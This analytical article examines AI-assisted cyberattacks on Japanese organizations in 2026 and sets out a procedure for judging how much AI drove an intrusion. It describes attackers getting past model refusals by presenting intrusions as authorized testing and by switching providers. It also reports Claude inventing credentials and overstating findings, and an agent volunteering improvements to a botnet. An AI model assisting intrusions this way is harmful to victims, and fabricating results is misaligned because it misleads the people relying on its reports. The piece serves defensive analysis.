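The Hacker News reports that in one of the Case B intrusions, the operator got into a geographic information system. These systems tie records to places on a map, such as who owns each plot of land in a city or where a utility's pipes run. Organizations often put them on the internet so that staff can open the maps away from the office. The owner of this one had left the default credentials in place, which manufacturers often print in the manual and which let anyone who knows them log in.

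The operator took cadastral records, which describe the boundaries and ownership of land, along with commercial records, Windows credentials and email data. The land records may have been the least valuable part, because anyone in Japan can pay a small fee to look up who owns a plot, though a whole database is more useful to a fraudster than single lookups. Windows credentials are more worrying, because the same account often works on many of an organization's machines. Stolen email helps a criminal write convincing messages to the victim's customers and suppliers. Mapping software doesn't normally hold credentials or email, so the operator had probably got past it to the machine it ran on, or to others on the network.

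Other attackers also target map servers. Joey Chen's *Countering AI with AI* (2026), from Cisco's research group Talos, reconstructs an operation against a Vietnamese government server. The intruder attacked passwords and tried to exploit web applications and ArcGIS, a widely used mapping product. Nothing connects that operation with Case B.

### Why the operator wanted other people's AI

The files on the Case B server indicate that the operator also designed the campaign to reach AI workflow platforms and inference services, in order to get a large amount of inference capacity at low cost. Inference means running a trained model to produce answers, and an inference service does this for its customers on its own computers. An AI workflow platform is software that connects a language model to a company's documents, mail and databases to automate office work. Such a platform usually stores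 keys, long strings of characters that give it access to a model. An intruder may be able to use the model at the company's expense, either through the platform or by copying the keys and using them elsewhere.

The Hacker News describes this only as an aim and doesn't say how much capacity the operator obtained, if any. An attacker would have reason to want the capacity, because model companies generally charge by the amount of text a model reads and writes, and an agent reads a great deal. Before each step it goes through its instructions, its notes and the output of the last tool. In a made-up example, an agent that needs 200 steps for one target and reads 20,000 words at each step would read four million words, and most targets yield nothing.

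The cost determines which targets are worth trying. Suppose one target in a hundred yields data that sells for $500. An attacker who pays for the model loses money by spending more than $5 per target, but one who uses somebody else's account can afford to try every target, however poor the odds.

Agents depend heavily on repeated attempts like these. Justin Elze of the security consultancy TrustedSec uses "volume of fire" to mean the number and breadth of attempts that a program like ARTEX can make, including follow-up requests that change with the target's responses. TrustedSec's *Accuracy Through Volume of Fire* argues that these programs don't need new methods of attack, because persistence and volume can be enough. If that's right, an attacker with a good agent platform will often run out of money for the model before running out of things to try.

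*The Exploit Was the Bottleneck* (Ezra and Zhang, 2026) describes a campaign that began on August 31, in which a single operator directed a few hundred agents at a print-management product used by schools and offices. The operator started with an empty workspace and broke into the first real victim less than four hours later. When the full campaign began the next morning, the agents compromised 11 organizations in 26 seconds. GreyNoise, a company that monitors scanning and attacks across the internet, eventually counted 395 compromised organizations in 48 countries.

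The same campaign is also a reason not to make too much of Case B's second aim. The campaign's operator used a cheap open-weight model, one that its developer has published for anyone to run. An attacker who can do that much damage with a cheap model doesn't need to steal an expensive one. But hundreds of agents still need powerful computers, and a stolen account on an inference service would provide those as well.

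Attackers may value stolen keys more for the protection they give than for the money they save. A model company that notices an attack can look up and close the account behind it, but if the attacker is using a stolen key, that account belongs to the customer whose key was stolen. The company then learns very little about the attacker, and closing the account cuts off a paying customer. Stolen keys therefore considerably weaken the control that model companies have over agent platforms.

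The owner of the workflow platform can lose data as well as money. The platform is useful because the company has connected it to internal documents and systems, so an intruder who came for the model may be able to steal from those too.

### Case C's routers, gateways and servers

The operator of Case C ran at least six campaigns from January to October 2026. TrendAI's researchers describe this person as "experienced, with established practices for automation and evidence management". AI helped only with the operator's tools and scripts. Trend Micro's Japanese account of the case mentions traces of AI in them.

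Most of the targets were edge devices from four manufacturers. Cisco, Citrix and F5 are American companies that sell to large organizations worldwide. Yamaha makes routers that many small and medium-sized companies in Japan use. An attacker with no interest in Japan would have little reason to learn how Yamaha's routers work, so their presence among the targets is a fairly good sign that Japanese networks were targeted deliberately.

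The operator gained access to these devices by exploiting published vulnerabilities, using the management functions that let administrators control a device remotely, or logging in with credentials found in configuration files. An intruder who logs in with a valid password looks much like an employee. The Straits Times reported that the servers in the JPCERT/CC investigation also seemed to be used to look for such configuration files.

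According to The Hacker News, the operator struck exposed VPN devices and WebLogic servers "opportunistically". A VPN device lets employees connect to the company's network from outside, and WebLogic is Oracle's software for running large business applications. An opportunistic attacker looks for a vulnerable machine first and then finds out who owns it. The ARTEX attackers seem to have started with the kind of victim they wanted, if GMO is right that they choose a country and an industry for each campaign.

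This way of working also explains the odd mix of countries in Case C. The operator's WebLogic discovery lists included organizations in the United Kingdom, France, Italy, Qatar and Colombia that have little in common apart from running the software. An entry on a discovery list probably means only that the operator had found a WebLogic server at that organization, so it is weaker evidence of an attack than the validation reports in Case A.

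Case C began about six months before ARTEX appeared on GitHub. The operator already had a working method that depended little on agent platforms, and AI probably made the programming faster, as it does for ordinary programmers.

Operators of this kind may also be hard to count. Investigators can recognize an AI platform from outside, but a server like the one in Case C has only scripts that AI helped to write, not a platform. Investigators counting AI attack servers could easily miss it, even if many experienced attackers now work this way.

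### The three cases side by side

| | Case A | Case B | Case C |
|---|---|---|---|
| TrendAI's label | AI-driven | AI-assisted | Limited AI assistance |
| Dates | October 2026 | August and September 2026 | January to October 2026 |
| Length | "A short period" | 24 days | About ten months, with at least six campaigns |
| Targets | At least 19 organizations that underwent validation | A geographic information server; also AI workflow platforms and inference services | Edge devices from Cisco, Citrix, F5 and Yamaha; WebLogic servers |
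| Way in | Weaknesses that agents found and tested | Default credentials, in one intrusion | Published vulnerabilities, management functions, credentials in configuration files |
| Taken or produced | A report on each organization, in one format, with an index of evidence | Land and commercial records, Windows credentials, email data | Tools and scripts; lists of WebLogic servers |
| Places | Japan (at least 16 organizations), Taiwan, Hong Kong | Japan | Japan; also the UK, France, Italy, Qatar and Colombia on discovery lists |
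| Language traces | Chinese; the platform could also make Japanese forms and login pages | Chinese | Chinese |
| AI model | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

The Hacker News itemizes stolen data only for Case B, which a person led. The agents in Case A may also have taken data, but the Case B theft is a good reason not to treat TrendAI's three labels as a ranking of harm, since losing email to a person with a default password is no less harmful than losing it to 44 agents.

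The dates also don't show that AI made the attacks faster, even though the operation with the most AI was apparently the shortest and the one with the least was by far the longest. Case A is counted in organizations (19) and Case C in campaigns (six), and nobody has published how many organizations each campaign reached. Case C may have lasted ten months because the operator was successful and saw no reason to stop.

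### Chinese-language traces and the question of a common operator

TECH+ reports that the three attacks share Chinese-language features. Language traces on a server can be notes, file names, menu text or code comments. Their value as evidence varies a lot, because some come from the operator and others come with the software.

In Case A, the server would contain some Chinese text no matter who ran it, because CyberStrikeAI itself works in Chinese. Tools that AI wrote for a particular operator could reveal more about that operator, since a language model usually answers in the language of the request. But attackers also copy scripts from one another, including the comments, and an attacker who wants to mislead investigators can ask a model to write comments in any language.

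Instructions an operator types to an AI are much better evidence. Trend Micro's *侵害までわずか6分* (*Only Six Minutes to Compromise*) analyzes more than 200 session logs from an attacker known as bandcampro, who instructed an AI agent in everyday Russian. A person giving hundreds of instructions over a month will probably use the language that comes most easily.

Even if all three operators in the Japanese cases speak Chinese, that is weak evidence that they are the same person. Suppose half of the attackers who target Japan leave Chinese traces. A single operator behind all three cases would then leave them in all three with a probability of one half, and three unrelated operators with a probability of one eighth. The shared language would therefore multiply the odds of a single operator, rather than three separate ones, by four. If 80 percent of attackers leave such traces, the factor is only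 about 1.6. Hundreds of servers seem to be attacking Japan and other countries, so the odds that any three belong to one person are presumably low to begin with, and would still be low after being multiplied by four.

Similar methods aren't enough to attribute attacks to the same group either. Trend Micro's *バイブハッキング* (*Vibe Hacking*) describes two campaigns against government agencies and financial institutions in Latin America, SHADOW-AETHER-040 and SHADOW-AETHER-064. In both, AI agents carried out the stages from initial access to data theft, and the attackers set up tunnels between their own servers and the victims'. Trend Micro nevertheless attributes the campaigns to separate groups and takes the resemblance as a sign that ways of misusing AI have spread among attackers. The two campaigns are much more alike than any two of the Japanese cases.

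TrendAI found no evidence that the three cases share an operator. Their differences also suggest separate people, since Case C shows long-established habits and a preference for network devices, while the operator of Case A handed the work to a ready-made platform. But these differences are limited evidence, because an experienced attacker might well have tried CyberStrikeAI on a fresh server in October, while Case C was still running. GMO also concluded that the ARTEX attackers prepare a separate machine for each campaign, so one operator could have used all three servers.

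Better evidence of a link would be something unrelated attackers are unlikely to share, such as the same private login key on two of the servers, or data stolen in one operation turning up in another. Without such evidence, it makes sense to treat the cases as separate, though nobody has shown that they are.

### The unknown models

TrendAI could not identify the AI models in any of the three cases, even though the servers held logs and command histories. In the bandcampro case, by contrast, the session logs came from Gemini CLI, Google's command-line agent, so the researchers knew which AI tool the attacker had used and could follow the work from day to day. Scripts like those in Case C contain much less information. Code may show signs that a model wrote it, but several models write similarly, and an operator who edits the code removes some of those signs.

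The agent platform in Case A had to connect to a model somewhere, but the address on the server may reveal only a reseller if the operator used one, as the attacker in the South Korean bank case seems to have done.

The gap matters most to the companies that make the models. If investigators can name the model, its maker can search its records for the attacker's account, close it, and find out why the safeguards didn't stop the requests. If the operator ran an open-weight model on a rented machine, there may be no account or records to find. Nobody can say which of these applies to the attacks on Japan, so the three cases can't show whether any particular company's safeguards failed. In Case B there may be more than one model to identify, because an operator relying on other people's accounts would have had to use whatever models the victims were paying for.

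## How to judge how much AI drove an intrusion

TrendAI could label the three operations without knowing which models the attackers used, because "AI-driven", "AI-assisted" and "limited AI assistance" describe how much of the work AI did. Investigators can use the same labels for other break-ins, but they could easily mislabel a whole attack as AI-driven after finding one AI program on a server.

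### From the evidence to a label

The short definitions in Trend Micro's headings don't say where one label ends and the next begins. The following procedure is one way to draw the lines:

1. Identify where the evidence comes from: the victim's logs, the attacker's server, or the records of the company that supplied the model.
2. Divide the intrusion into planning, tool building, execution and record-keeping.
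3. For each part, ask who decided what to do and who did it. Write "unknown" where the evidence doesn't say.
4. Assign a label, giving the most weight to execution.
5. State the confidence for each part, and name the evidence that would change it.

The fourth step is to label the operation. It is AI-driven if AI chose and carried out most of the steps against the targets, even if a person picked the targets. It is AI-assisted if people chose those steps and AI helped them plan the operation and build tools. If AI only helped write the tools, its assistance was limited. If no evidence shows whether people or AI carried out the attack, the investigator should leave the label open.

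Sophos' *AI セキュリティ 2026 年版* (2026) describes a case that shows why the intrusion has to be divided first. In May 2026 the company found an attacker running about a dozen AI agents inside a customer's network. The agents worked through a commercial coding assistant, each on its own virtual machine, and wrote and tested malware meant to get past three security products. They produced about 80 modules and more than 70 evasion techniques, and saved each revision in a version control system. The attacker later used the results to deploy ransomware and steal data.

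Agents did most of the tool building there, and the operator seems to have carried out the attack. By TrendAI's definitions this is probably "limited AI assistance". That label is correct about the execution but sounds far too mild for agents that, according to Sophos, cut weeks of manual work to days. Stating what the agents did and what the operator did alongside the label would keep readers from taking "limited" to mean unimportant.

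The third step separates deciding from acting, because whoever decides on an action often isn't the one who carries it out. The clearest example is in the session logs of bandcampro, the Russian-speaking attacker who worked through Gemini CLI. Trend Micro calculated that the attacker personally did only 11 percent of the work, but that figure doesn't measure who made the decisions. The AI designed the system, wrote the code, installed it and fixed the faults. It moved the command and control of a live botnet to a new server in six minutes, but the attacker had asked for the move. The AI also offered improvements 59 times without being asked, and whenever the attacker accepted one, the decision was partly the AI's.

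### What the victim, the attacker's server and the model company can show

A victim's logs seldom show who or what sent a request, so investigators have to infer it from the pattern.

On October 9, 2026, the Japanese company Cyber Security Cloud published one of the more careful attempts to infer the use of AI from such data, *国内で相次ぐ不正アクセス、AIエージェントによる攻撃の可能性*. Its analysts started from two internet addresses that another security firm, Macnica, had told companies to look for, and searched their own traffic records from September 18 to October 8. They found that 326 addresses had sent more than 1,200 requests to a website in about 40 minutes, and that similar activity had occurred several times. They concluded that one attacker was responsible because the same identifier appeared in requests from different addresses.

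In one example, the attacker first tried to get around a site's login by entering database commands in its input fields. When that failed, the attacker logged in with an ordinary account, apparently created in advance, and tried the same trick on the pages behind the login. When that also failed, the attacker looked for a way to take other users' loyalty points on sites that had them. The attacker tried everything once and did not come back on another day. The software also varied from site to site.

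Cyber Security Cloud reasoned that there were too many requests for a person working by hand, but that they lacked the bursts and regular patterns of an ordinary attack tool. The attacker also seemed to read each response before choosing the next move. The company concluded that the attacker could have used an AI agent or something close to one, but said that neither it nor Macnica had found any direct trace of AI.

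That conclusion is about as strong as the data allows, because an agent and a competent person with good scripts would both explain the pattern well. Twelve hundred requests in 40 minutes is one every two seconds, which is too fast for typing but slow for a script. A skilled person could write a script that pauses between requests and changes addresses, then read the results and start another one. Forty minutes is enough time to do that a few times, and human testers also try the login before the pages behind it.

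In ITmedia NEWS' *止まらない不正アクセス、背景にAIの“超高速攻撃”か* (2026), Kazuhiro Nakanishi of the internet company Akamai said of the Japanese attacks that nobody outside can establish whether a particular incident involved AI, but that it would be more unnatural to think attackers weren't using it. Both can be true, since it can be very likely that many attacks in a wave used AI while any one of them remains uncertain. Nakanishi argued that human attackers tended to try one serious flaw on many targets, while the recent attacks seemed to chain together several minor weaknesses, which AI does much better than people. *「異常な事態」、AI悪用は「否定する方が難しい状況」* (井上, 2026) reports that specialists from three security firms also found AI misuse in the wave harder to deny than to accept. This is a reasonable starting assumption, but it isn't evidence from any single break-in.

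The attacker's server is much better evidence of who did what. Check Point's *Inside ARTEX* (2026), which draws on a view inside ARTEX users' consoles, found that attackers can set an objective and leave the agents to find vulnerabilities, exploit them and pursue the goal, often with very little human involvement. Such evidence answers both questions in the third step, which a victim's logs rarely do. The server is weaker evidence of results, because a file that records a break-in is only the attacker's version of events. It may also hold no record of work done elsewhere, such as an operator asking a chatbot for advice on a laptop.

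The company that supplies the model can see what the attacker asked, what the model answered, which tools it called and when. Its records also cover work done outside the victim's systems. According to Trend Micro's *Anthropicの脅威インテリジェンスレポートを読み解く* (2025), Anthropic's threat report of August 2025 found criminals using AI at every stage from reconnaissance to ransom negotiations. A victim receives the ransom demand but can't see whether a person or a model worked out the amount.

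But each company sees only its own model. Hayato Sasaki of Japan's National Institute for Defense Studies discusses an attack on Mexican government agencies in *高度なサイバー攻撃キャンペーンにおけるAI悪用によるスケール化のインパクトと対策* (2026). According to Gambit Security, which investigated the attack, the attacker used Claude Code and turned to ChatGPT when Claude refused, so neither Anthropic nor OpenAI would have had the whole conversation. A model company also can't see what a person types into another window, so its records tend to make the AI's share look larger than it was.

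### Traces of AI and how they mislead

Emily Jia, who writes for the security company ReliaQuest, advises defenders to stop looking for one obvious "AI tell". This is good advice for investigators too, because each of the usual traces has an ordinary explanation that they need to rule out.

Saved prompts and session histories are the best evidence. They contain the instructions and the model's replies in order, which let Trend Micro estimate bandcampro's share of the work. But the attacker may be lying to the model. The Mexican attacker pretended to be doing a penetration test or bug bounty work, so someone reading only the prompts might have thought the intrusion was authorized. A history may also be incomplete if failures were deleted or a second account is missing.

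Agent configurations are files that specify an agent's model, tools and instructions. They are good evidence of what an operator had prepared, but the operator may never have run the software. Check Point identified 2,557 systems that had hosted ARTEX, but that number is weak evidence of how many attacks took place, because some of the people who installed ARTEX must have looked at it once and abandoned it. To establish whether an operator used the software in an attack, an investigator can look for task histories, output files and charges from a model provider, and check whether their dates match the attack.

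The 19 reports in Case A were an important clue because they had the same format. People who take notes during an attack skip fields and change the layout, so the consistency suggests that a program wrote the reports. The program doesn't have to be AI, because vulnerability scanners were filling in templates long before language models existed. Tidy records don't require a platform either, since the operator of Case C also had an established way of managing evidence, and AI did very little in that case. The reports in Case A are persuasive mainly because they were on a server with a platform that runs AI agents and writes such reports. They would be better evidence if the text also varied with the findings, for example by explaining why an agent had rejected a lead.

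Code style is weaker evidence. Language models tend to write long, polite comments and handle errors that are very unlikely to occur, but so do some careful programmers. Many programmers also now use AI for legitimate work, and an attacker may have copied AI-written code from a public project. Even when a model clearly wrote a program, that is evidence only of how the tool was built.

Some malware is an exception, because it uses AI while it runs. Trend Micro's *AI駆動型マルウェアとは何か?* (2025) distinguishes malware that a criminal had an AI write from "AI-driven malware", which contains prompts and uses a model to write part of its code during the attack. LAMEHUG, found in July 2025, is AI-driven in this sense. A prompt inside malware is therefore evidence that AI was used during the attack. But the prompt may cover only one small task, so "AI-driven malware" doesn't necessarily mean an AI-driven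 operation.

Speed alone shows automation but not necessarily AI, since a script can send a thousand requests in the time a language model needs to write one sentence. The attacker's response to something unexpected is more informative. Trend Micro's *2026年上半期の脅威動向を分析* (2026) describes JADEPUFFER, reportedly the first autonomous ransomware, which appeared in July 2026. When a step failed, the agent diagnosed the error and retried with a correction within tens of seconds. A script can retry quickly, but it can only make corrections its author anticipated, and a person would usually need longer to read the error and rewrite the code. Repeated repairs, each suited to a different error, are therefore good evidence that a model is involved. A slow attack may also involve a model, since an operator can tell an agent to wait.

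An agent's own claim of success can also mislead investigators, because the agent may have misread an error page. In the Mexican case, press reports put the loss at about 195 million tax and resident records, but the national electoral institute and the state government of Jalisco, both among the alleged victims, denied any harm. As of May 2026, Sasaki found no official account of the details. The denials are a reason to check whether the stolen files exist and match the victim's data, though they don't show that an AI invented the breaches, since organizations sometimes deny real ones. Until someone has checked, an investigator should record a success in an agent's log as a claim.

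### The three cases, part by part

The table applies the procedure to TrendAI's three cases. "F" marks a finding TrendAI reported, and "I" marks an inference from those findings.

| | Case A | Case B | Case C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence | Attacker's server (F) | Attacker's server (F) | Attacker's server (F) |
| Planning | A person chose mostly Japanese targets (I); agents chose the steps for each one (I) | People decided, and a language model helped (F) | The operator decided (I) |
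| Tool building | The operator used a ready-made platform (F) | People decided (I); a language model sped up the work (F) | The operator decided (I); AI helped write tools and scripts (F) |
| Execution | Agents carried out the work (F); a person may have approved some steps (I) | A person led (F) and probably ran the tools (I) | The operator decided and acted (I), using established automation (F) |
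| Record-keeping | The platform wrote the reports and the index of evidence (F) | Unknown | The operator, with established methods (F) |
| Label | AI-driven (F) | AI-assisted (F) | Limited AI assistance (F) |
| Confidence in the label | High for validation, low for later stages (I) | Moderate (I) | Moderate (I) |

Much of the table is inference, because TrendAI's findings are firmer about who acted than about who decided. In Case A, agents clearly did the testing, but it is much less clear how often a person stepped in. A log of approvals could resolve this. "AI-driven" would still be the right label if the operator only pressed a button to continue, but if the operator chose each agent's next step, the label should be "AI-assisted", despite the 44 agents.

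The confidence rating for Case A is split because the published counts stop at validation, and labeling what the agents did afterward would require evidence of a specific break-in.

The label could understate AI's role in Cases B and C. When a skilled person works largely by hand, investigators are more likely to miss AI use than to infer it wrongly, because the person can retype a chatbot's suggestion without leaving a trace of its source. The operator of Case C may have asked a model which routers to try first, in which case AI also helped with the planning. "Limited AI assistance" should therefore mean that the evidence supports only this much AI use. A model company's records could justify raising the label, and nothing found so far suggests that they would lower it.

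TrendAI concluded that a person was in charge in Case B, but the published summary doesn't list the files that led to this conclusion. It is believable because the researchers had the logs and command histories, but outsiders can't check it, so it is listed in the table with only moderate confidence.

### GMO's inference and the server that supported it

GMO Cybersecurity by Ierae provides a useful test because it studied the same wave of attacks using two kinds of evidence. On October 14, 2026, it inferred from forensic logs that AI was probably carrying out attacks on Japanese companies. Five days later, it reported that it had examined the attackers' infrastructure and found ARTEX in use.

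On October 14, the procedure would have left the label undecided. The evidence came from victims, so it could support "probably AI" for execution but revealed almost nothing about planning or tool building. By October 19, "AI-driven" was the best label for the server GMO examined, because ARTEX chooses and runs its own steps. People probably still chose which country to attack, as they seem to have done in Case A. The label doesn't extend to every company on the target list, since a server that used ARTEX against one site may have run a plain script against another.

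The server confirmed GMO's earlier estimate, as GMO wrote, but one correct inference is weak evidence that investigators can generally recognize AI from logs. If three-quarters of the attacks on Japan that month had used AI, someone who always answered "AI" without reading any logs would have been right three-quarters of the time. Security firms are also more likely to publish a suspicion of AI use that proved correct than one where the attacker turned out to be a person using a well-written script.

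For a fairer and inexpensive test, researchers could run ARTEX against isolated copies of a website, have skilled people attack the same copies with ordinary tools, and ask other investigators to tell the two apart from the logs. The share they got right would show how reliable an inference like GMO's is. AhnLab has already run ARTEX on an isolated network, so the setup isn't a great obstacle. The results would go out of date as models improved, and an agent told to imitate a person might fool all the investigators, but even a rough error rate would be better than relying on each firm's own judgment, as happens now.

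### The Claude Code espionage campaign and its 80 to 90 percent

In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it linked to the Chinese state had used Claude Code for espionage that September. The group, which Trend Micro's *2025年の標的型攻撃(APT)を総括* (2026) calls GTG-1002, targeted about 30 organizations around the world, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. According to Trend Micro's *Redefining Enterprise Defense in the Era of AI-Led Cyberattacks*, the attackers got Claude to carry out reconnaissance, write exploit code, collect credentials and copy out sensitive data by presenting the work as legitimate defensive testing. Anthropic, which could see how the attackers used its model, estimated that the AI had done 80 to 90 percent of the work.

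According to Anthropic's report, people chose the targets, built the system that directed Claude, and approved important transitions, such as going from reconnaissance to exploitation. Anthropic estimated that people made perhaps four to six critical decisions per campaign. Under the procedure, people decided the overall plan, while Claude did most of the execution and kept much of the record. The label "AI-driven" can be applied with fairly high confidence because Anthropic had both the requests and Claude's replies.

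The percentage deserves less confidence, because it depends on what one counts. Anthropic based it on the pace, volume and pattern of the activity, and did not publish a count that others could repeat. If an agent takes 950 actions in an operation and a person takes 50, the AI does 95 percent of the work, but the person may still make most of the important decisions, say six out of ten. Anthropic's figure concerns the tactical work, so it doesn't contradict the report's account of people in charge, although many readers took it to mean that Claude had run the campaign almost alone.

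Bandcampro's logs give a very similar figure, with the attacker doing 11 percent of the work and the AI doing the other 89 percent. But bandcampro was a single criminal with a small botnet who also planned telephone scams against elderly people, while GTG-1002 targeted large companies and governments. The AI's share of the work is therefore a poor guide to how skilled or dangerous an attacker is.

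Anthropic also reported that Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes made them up. It claimed to have obtained credentials that didn't work, and it presented publicly available information as an important discovery. The attackers had to check its results, which Anthropic considered an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. These errors make the percentage a little less reliable as a measure of the AI's contribution, because a false discovery still counts as activity. If a fifth of an agent's actions followed up false discoveries, its share of the useful work would be smaller than its share of all the work. Because of these errors, a model company also shouldn't treat a success in its own records as a breach until the victim confirms it.

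The report drew criticism as soon as it came out. Dan Tentler, founder of the security firm Phobos Group, told the news site Ars Technica that he didn't believe attackers could make a model so cooperative when everyone else had to put up with refusals and nonsense. Other researchers compared Claude's role with that of hacking tools that have long automated parts of an attack. Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, objected that Anthropic had published no indicators of compromise, such as internet addresses and file fingerprints, which other companies could look for in their own logs.

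Beaumont's objection is the most serious one for grading the case, because without such indicators outsiders can't compare the model's records with what happened at the targets. Anthropic had said that it notified affected organizations and worked with the authorities, so some people could check more than the public could, but this only partly answers the objection. Anthropic's announcement had also said that the AI made thousands of requests per second. Within a day, the company corrected this to thousands of requests, often several per second. Ordinary scripts can easily make several requests per second, so readers who had found the original speed the most convincing sign of AI had to rely on the session records, which they couldn't see.

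The comparison with older tools is fair for many individual steps, since running a scanner through Claude doesn't make the scan more intelligent. But a scanner can't interpret its own results and decide which stolen password to try next, and Anthropic described Claude doing that sort of work. The comparison therefore casts more doubt on how much the AI added that was new than on how much of the work it did.

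Later evidence has weakened Tentler's doubt more than the others. Check Point Research's *AI Threat Landscape Digest March-April 2026* (2026) found several criminal operations that had relied on commercial Claude Code throughout campaigns lasting weeks, and concluded that attackers had moved from using AI for planning and development to using it in live operations. These cases make it much easier to believe that GTG-1002 got Claude to do most of the work. Confirming the figure of 80 to 90 percent would still require the session records and a stated way of counting.

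## Whether AI changed how attackers get in or only how many targets they try

TrendAI does not think AI gave the attackers in its three cases any new way to break in. In a statement quoted by The Hacker News, its researchers say that AI "has increased the attackers' workforce" but that the work "still consists of looking for unlocked doors". They think that the kinds of door and the reasons they are open haven't changed, but that attackers can now try thousands at once.

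This fits the published details of Case B, where one intrusion needed only a default password, and of Case C, where the operator used published vulnerabilities and stored passwords. Nobody has published which weaknesses the agents found in Case A, so the conclusion is hardest to check for the operation where AI did the most.

Even if TrendAI is right, attackers can still do a lot of damage with old techniques if they make enough attempts.

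### What a hundred times as many attempts are worth

In a hypothetical example, 0.5 percent of organizations have a weakness that a certain attacker can use. An attacker who tries 20 organizations can expect 0.1 successes (20 × 0.005) and has about a 9.5 percent chance of at least one (1 − 0.995^20). An attacker who tries the same methods on 2,000 organizations can expect ten successes and has less than a one in 20,000 chance of failing everywhere.

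More attempts are worst for organizations with an open weakness, such as a default password kept for years, that have escaped a break-in because no attacker tried them. If an attacker picks at random among 100,000 organizations, a given organization has a 1 in 5,000 chance of being tried when the attacker makes 20 attempts, and a 1 in 50 chance when the attacker makes 2,000. If a hundred attackers each try 2,000 organizations, the chance that at least one of them tries that organization is 87 percent.

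The calculation for the attacker assumes that the attempts are independent, but real targets often share software and suppliers. In an extreme case, the 2,000 organizations would fall into 20 groups of 100, with each group running the same system, so that an attacker could get into either every organization in a group or none of them. The attacker can still expect ten successes on average. But only 20 of the attempts are now independent, so the chance of getting in anywhere falls back to 9.5 percent, and a success gives access to 100 organizations at once. Some of the targets on the first ARTEX server that GMO examined probably shared software or suppliers, since nine of the roughly 20 companies ran sites in the same industry.

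Attackers also don't pick targets at random. A list of servers that run a product with a known flaw should yield far more than 0.5 percent. The odds also change during a campaign, because both sides learn from the early attempts. Sasaki, the Japanese defense researcher, points to campaigns in 2024 and 2025 against thousands of network devices made by Ivanti. Defenders caught each wave within a month, partly because the attacks were so widespread. He doesn't know whether those attackers used AI, but with or without it, the 2,000th attempt may fail because an early victim warned others.

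Some real campaigns have had yields close to the invented one. Cisco's Talos recovered the files of an apparently French-speaking operator who had a list of 9,180 machines and had collected data from 54 of them, or 0.6 percent. A Turkish-speaking operator tried weak passwords on more than 8,800 control pages for a file-sharing program and got into 68, or 0.8 percent. The same operator also got into hundreds of machines running another file-sharing program, most of which still had the default password. At one point, this operator had 582 machines mining cryptocurrency.

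Talos found signs of AI use throughout the Turkish speaker's servers, but nothing that directly connected AI to the mining tools, so AI may have had little to do with that success. A third operator, who spoke Portuguese, had an AI write and run a program that tried about 1.9 million passwords on a website, and none of them worked. More attempts multiply an attacker's existing chance of getting in, which was close to zero here because the site had no password weak enough to guess.

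### Where the extra labor goes

Attackers could try thousands of targets before they had language models. Sasaki makes this objection in his May 2026 commentary, writing that criminals had long since automated phishing and attacks on internet-facing devices. Such devices are easy to attack with a script because all units of the same product work the same way.

Every organization's internal network is different, so an intruder has to explore it, work out which machines matter and avoid setting off alarms. This took experienced people, and the shortage of them limited how many serious intrusions a group could run. Sasaki worries less about attackers using AI to break in than about AI doing this later work, as Claude did in the 2025 espionage campaign. If he is right, "workforce" describes what AI added better than "the ability to try thousands at once". He also doubts that AI helped attackers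 overcome a Japanese language barrier, at least in this kind of attack, because an intruder in a network hardly needs Japanese.

Three bodies of evidence show what attackers do with the extra labor, and each comes from a different and rather biased sample.

JPCERT/CC's inquiry is the broadest, with roughly 1,000 suspected servers. The Straits Times reported on November 15, 2026, that some of the servers apparently looked for weaknesses and configuration files and also held tools for taking apart smartphone apps. Investigators believe attackers studied the apps and then tried to get in through the interfaces the apps use to exchange data with other systems.

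Those interfaces and the methods for finding them are as old as the apps, but the work is slow. An attacker with AI agents can do it for companies that would not have been worth the effort before. This makes TrendAI's distinction between more work and new ways in less clear, because an interface that took too much effort to find was not a practical way in.

The investigators identified AI tools on servers they had discovered, so they were more likely to find well-known platforms on machines visible from outside. They would miss an operator like the one in Case C, and some of the 1,000 servers may belong to researchers or testers. The Straits Times doesn't give a comparable figure from before October or report how many break-ins succeeded. The inquiry is good evidence that the tools are widespread, but it can't show how much they increased the number of attacks.

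Guru, Moix and Klein (2026), in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, studied 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They summarized each account's activity and matched the techniques in the summary to MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalog of what attackers do. They also gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100 that combines the threat the user posed, how much the model contributed, and the actual or possible harm.

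About 69 percent of the accounts used Claude to develop tools or other capabilities, mostly malware. Only 54 accounts, or 6.5 percent, used it for lateral movement, which means moving from one compromised machine to others on the same network. But work inside networks was becoming more common, an early stage of the shift that Sasaki was worried about. Between the first and second halves of the year, requests to list a network's user accounts rose by 8.9 percent and automated data theft by 6.2 percent, while phishing fell by 8.6 percent. The share of Claude accounts with a medium or higher risk score rose from 33 to 56 percent.

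All 13,873 actions in the study fit into the existing catalog, but this gives only limited support to TrendAI's view that the methods are old, because the catalog's categories are broad. An attack on a public web server goes into the same category whether the flaw is ten years old or an AI has just found it.

The study also includes only Claude users whom Anthropic caught and whose activity it could describe in enough detail. Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the rise in risk. The rise is in the share of risky accounts, so it doesn't show how many attackers there are in total.

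Talos studied what attackers left behind, mainly the logs and instruction files that programs such as Claude Code and Cursor save on the user's machine. Its sample therefore favors careless attackers, and Talos implies this when it writes that "actors make mistakes and chatbots leave artifacts". Talos then chose cases to show the variety of what it found. The cases are unusually detailed, but they can't show how common any kind of attacker is.

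### How much the operator's skill matters

Talos concludes that an attacker's existing skill largely determines what AI can do for them. One novice had an AI model write a program to knock websites offline with floods of traffic, and seems to have controlled nearly 2,000 hijacked Android televisions. But when the requests began to look suspicious, the model started refusing to help with repairs, which the novice couldn't make alone.

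At the more advanced end, Talos describes Hephaestus, a toolkit with more than a dozen specialized agents and 15 written playbooks. It could run an operation from reconnaissance to persistence without a human operator, and the people behind it broke into several organizations, mostly in Southeast Asia. One playbook used passwords from earlier data leaks, so even this system relied, at least in part, on an old way of getting in.

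The French-speaking operator was somewhere in between. This person knew how to run an intrusion but was a mediocre programmer, and used AI to turn other people's published research into a system for stealing passwords and keys. Some of its features didn't work as advertised, and Talos saw no sign of original vulnerability research. The operator's notes mention a list of 90 million web addresses, enough that even a bad program could find something.

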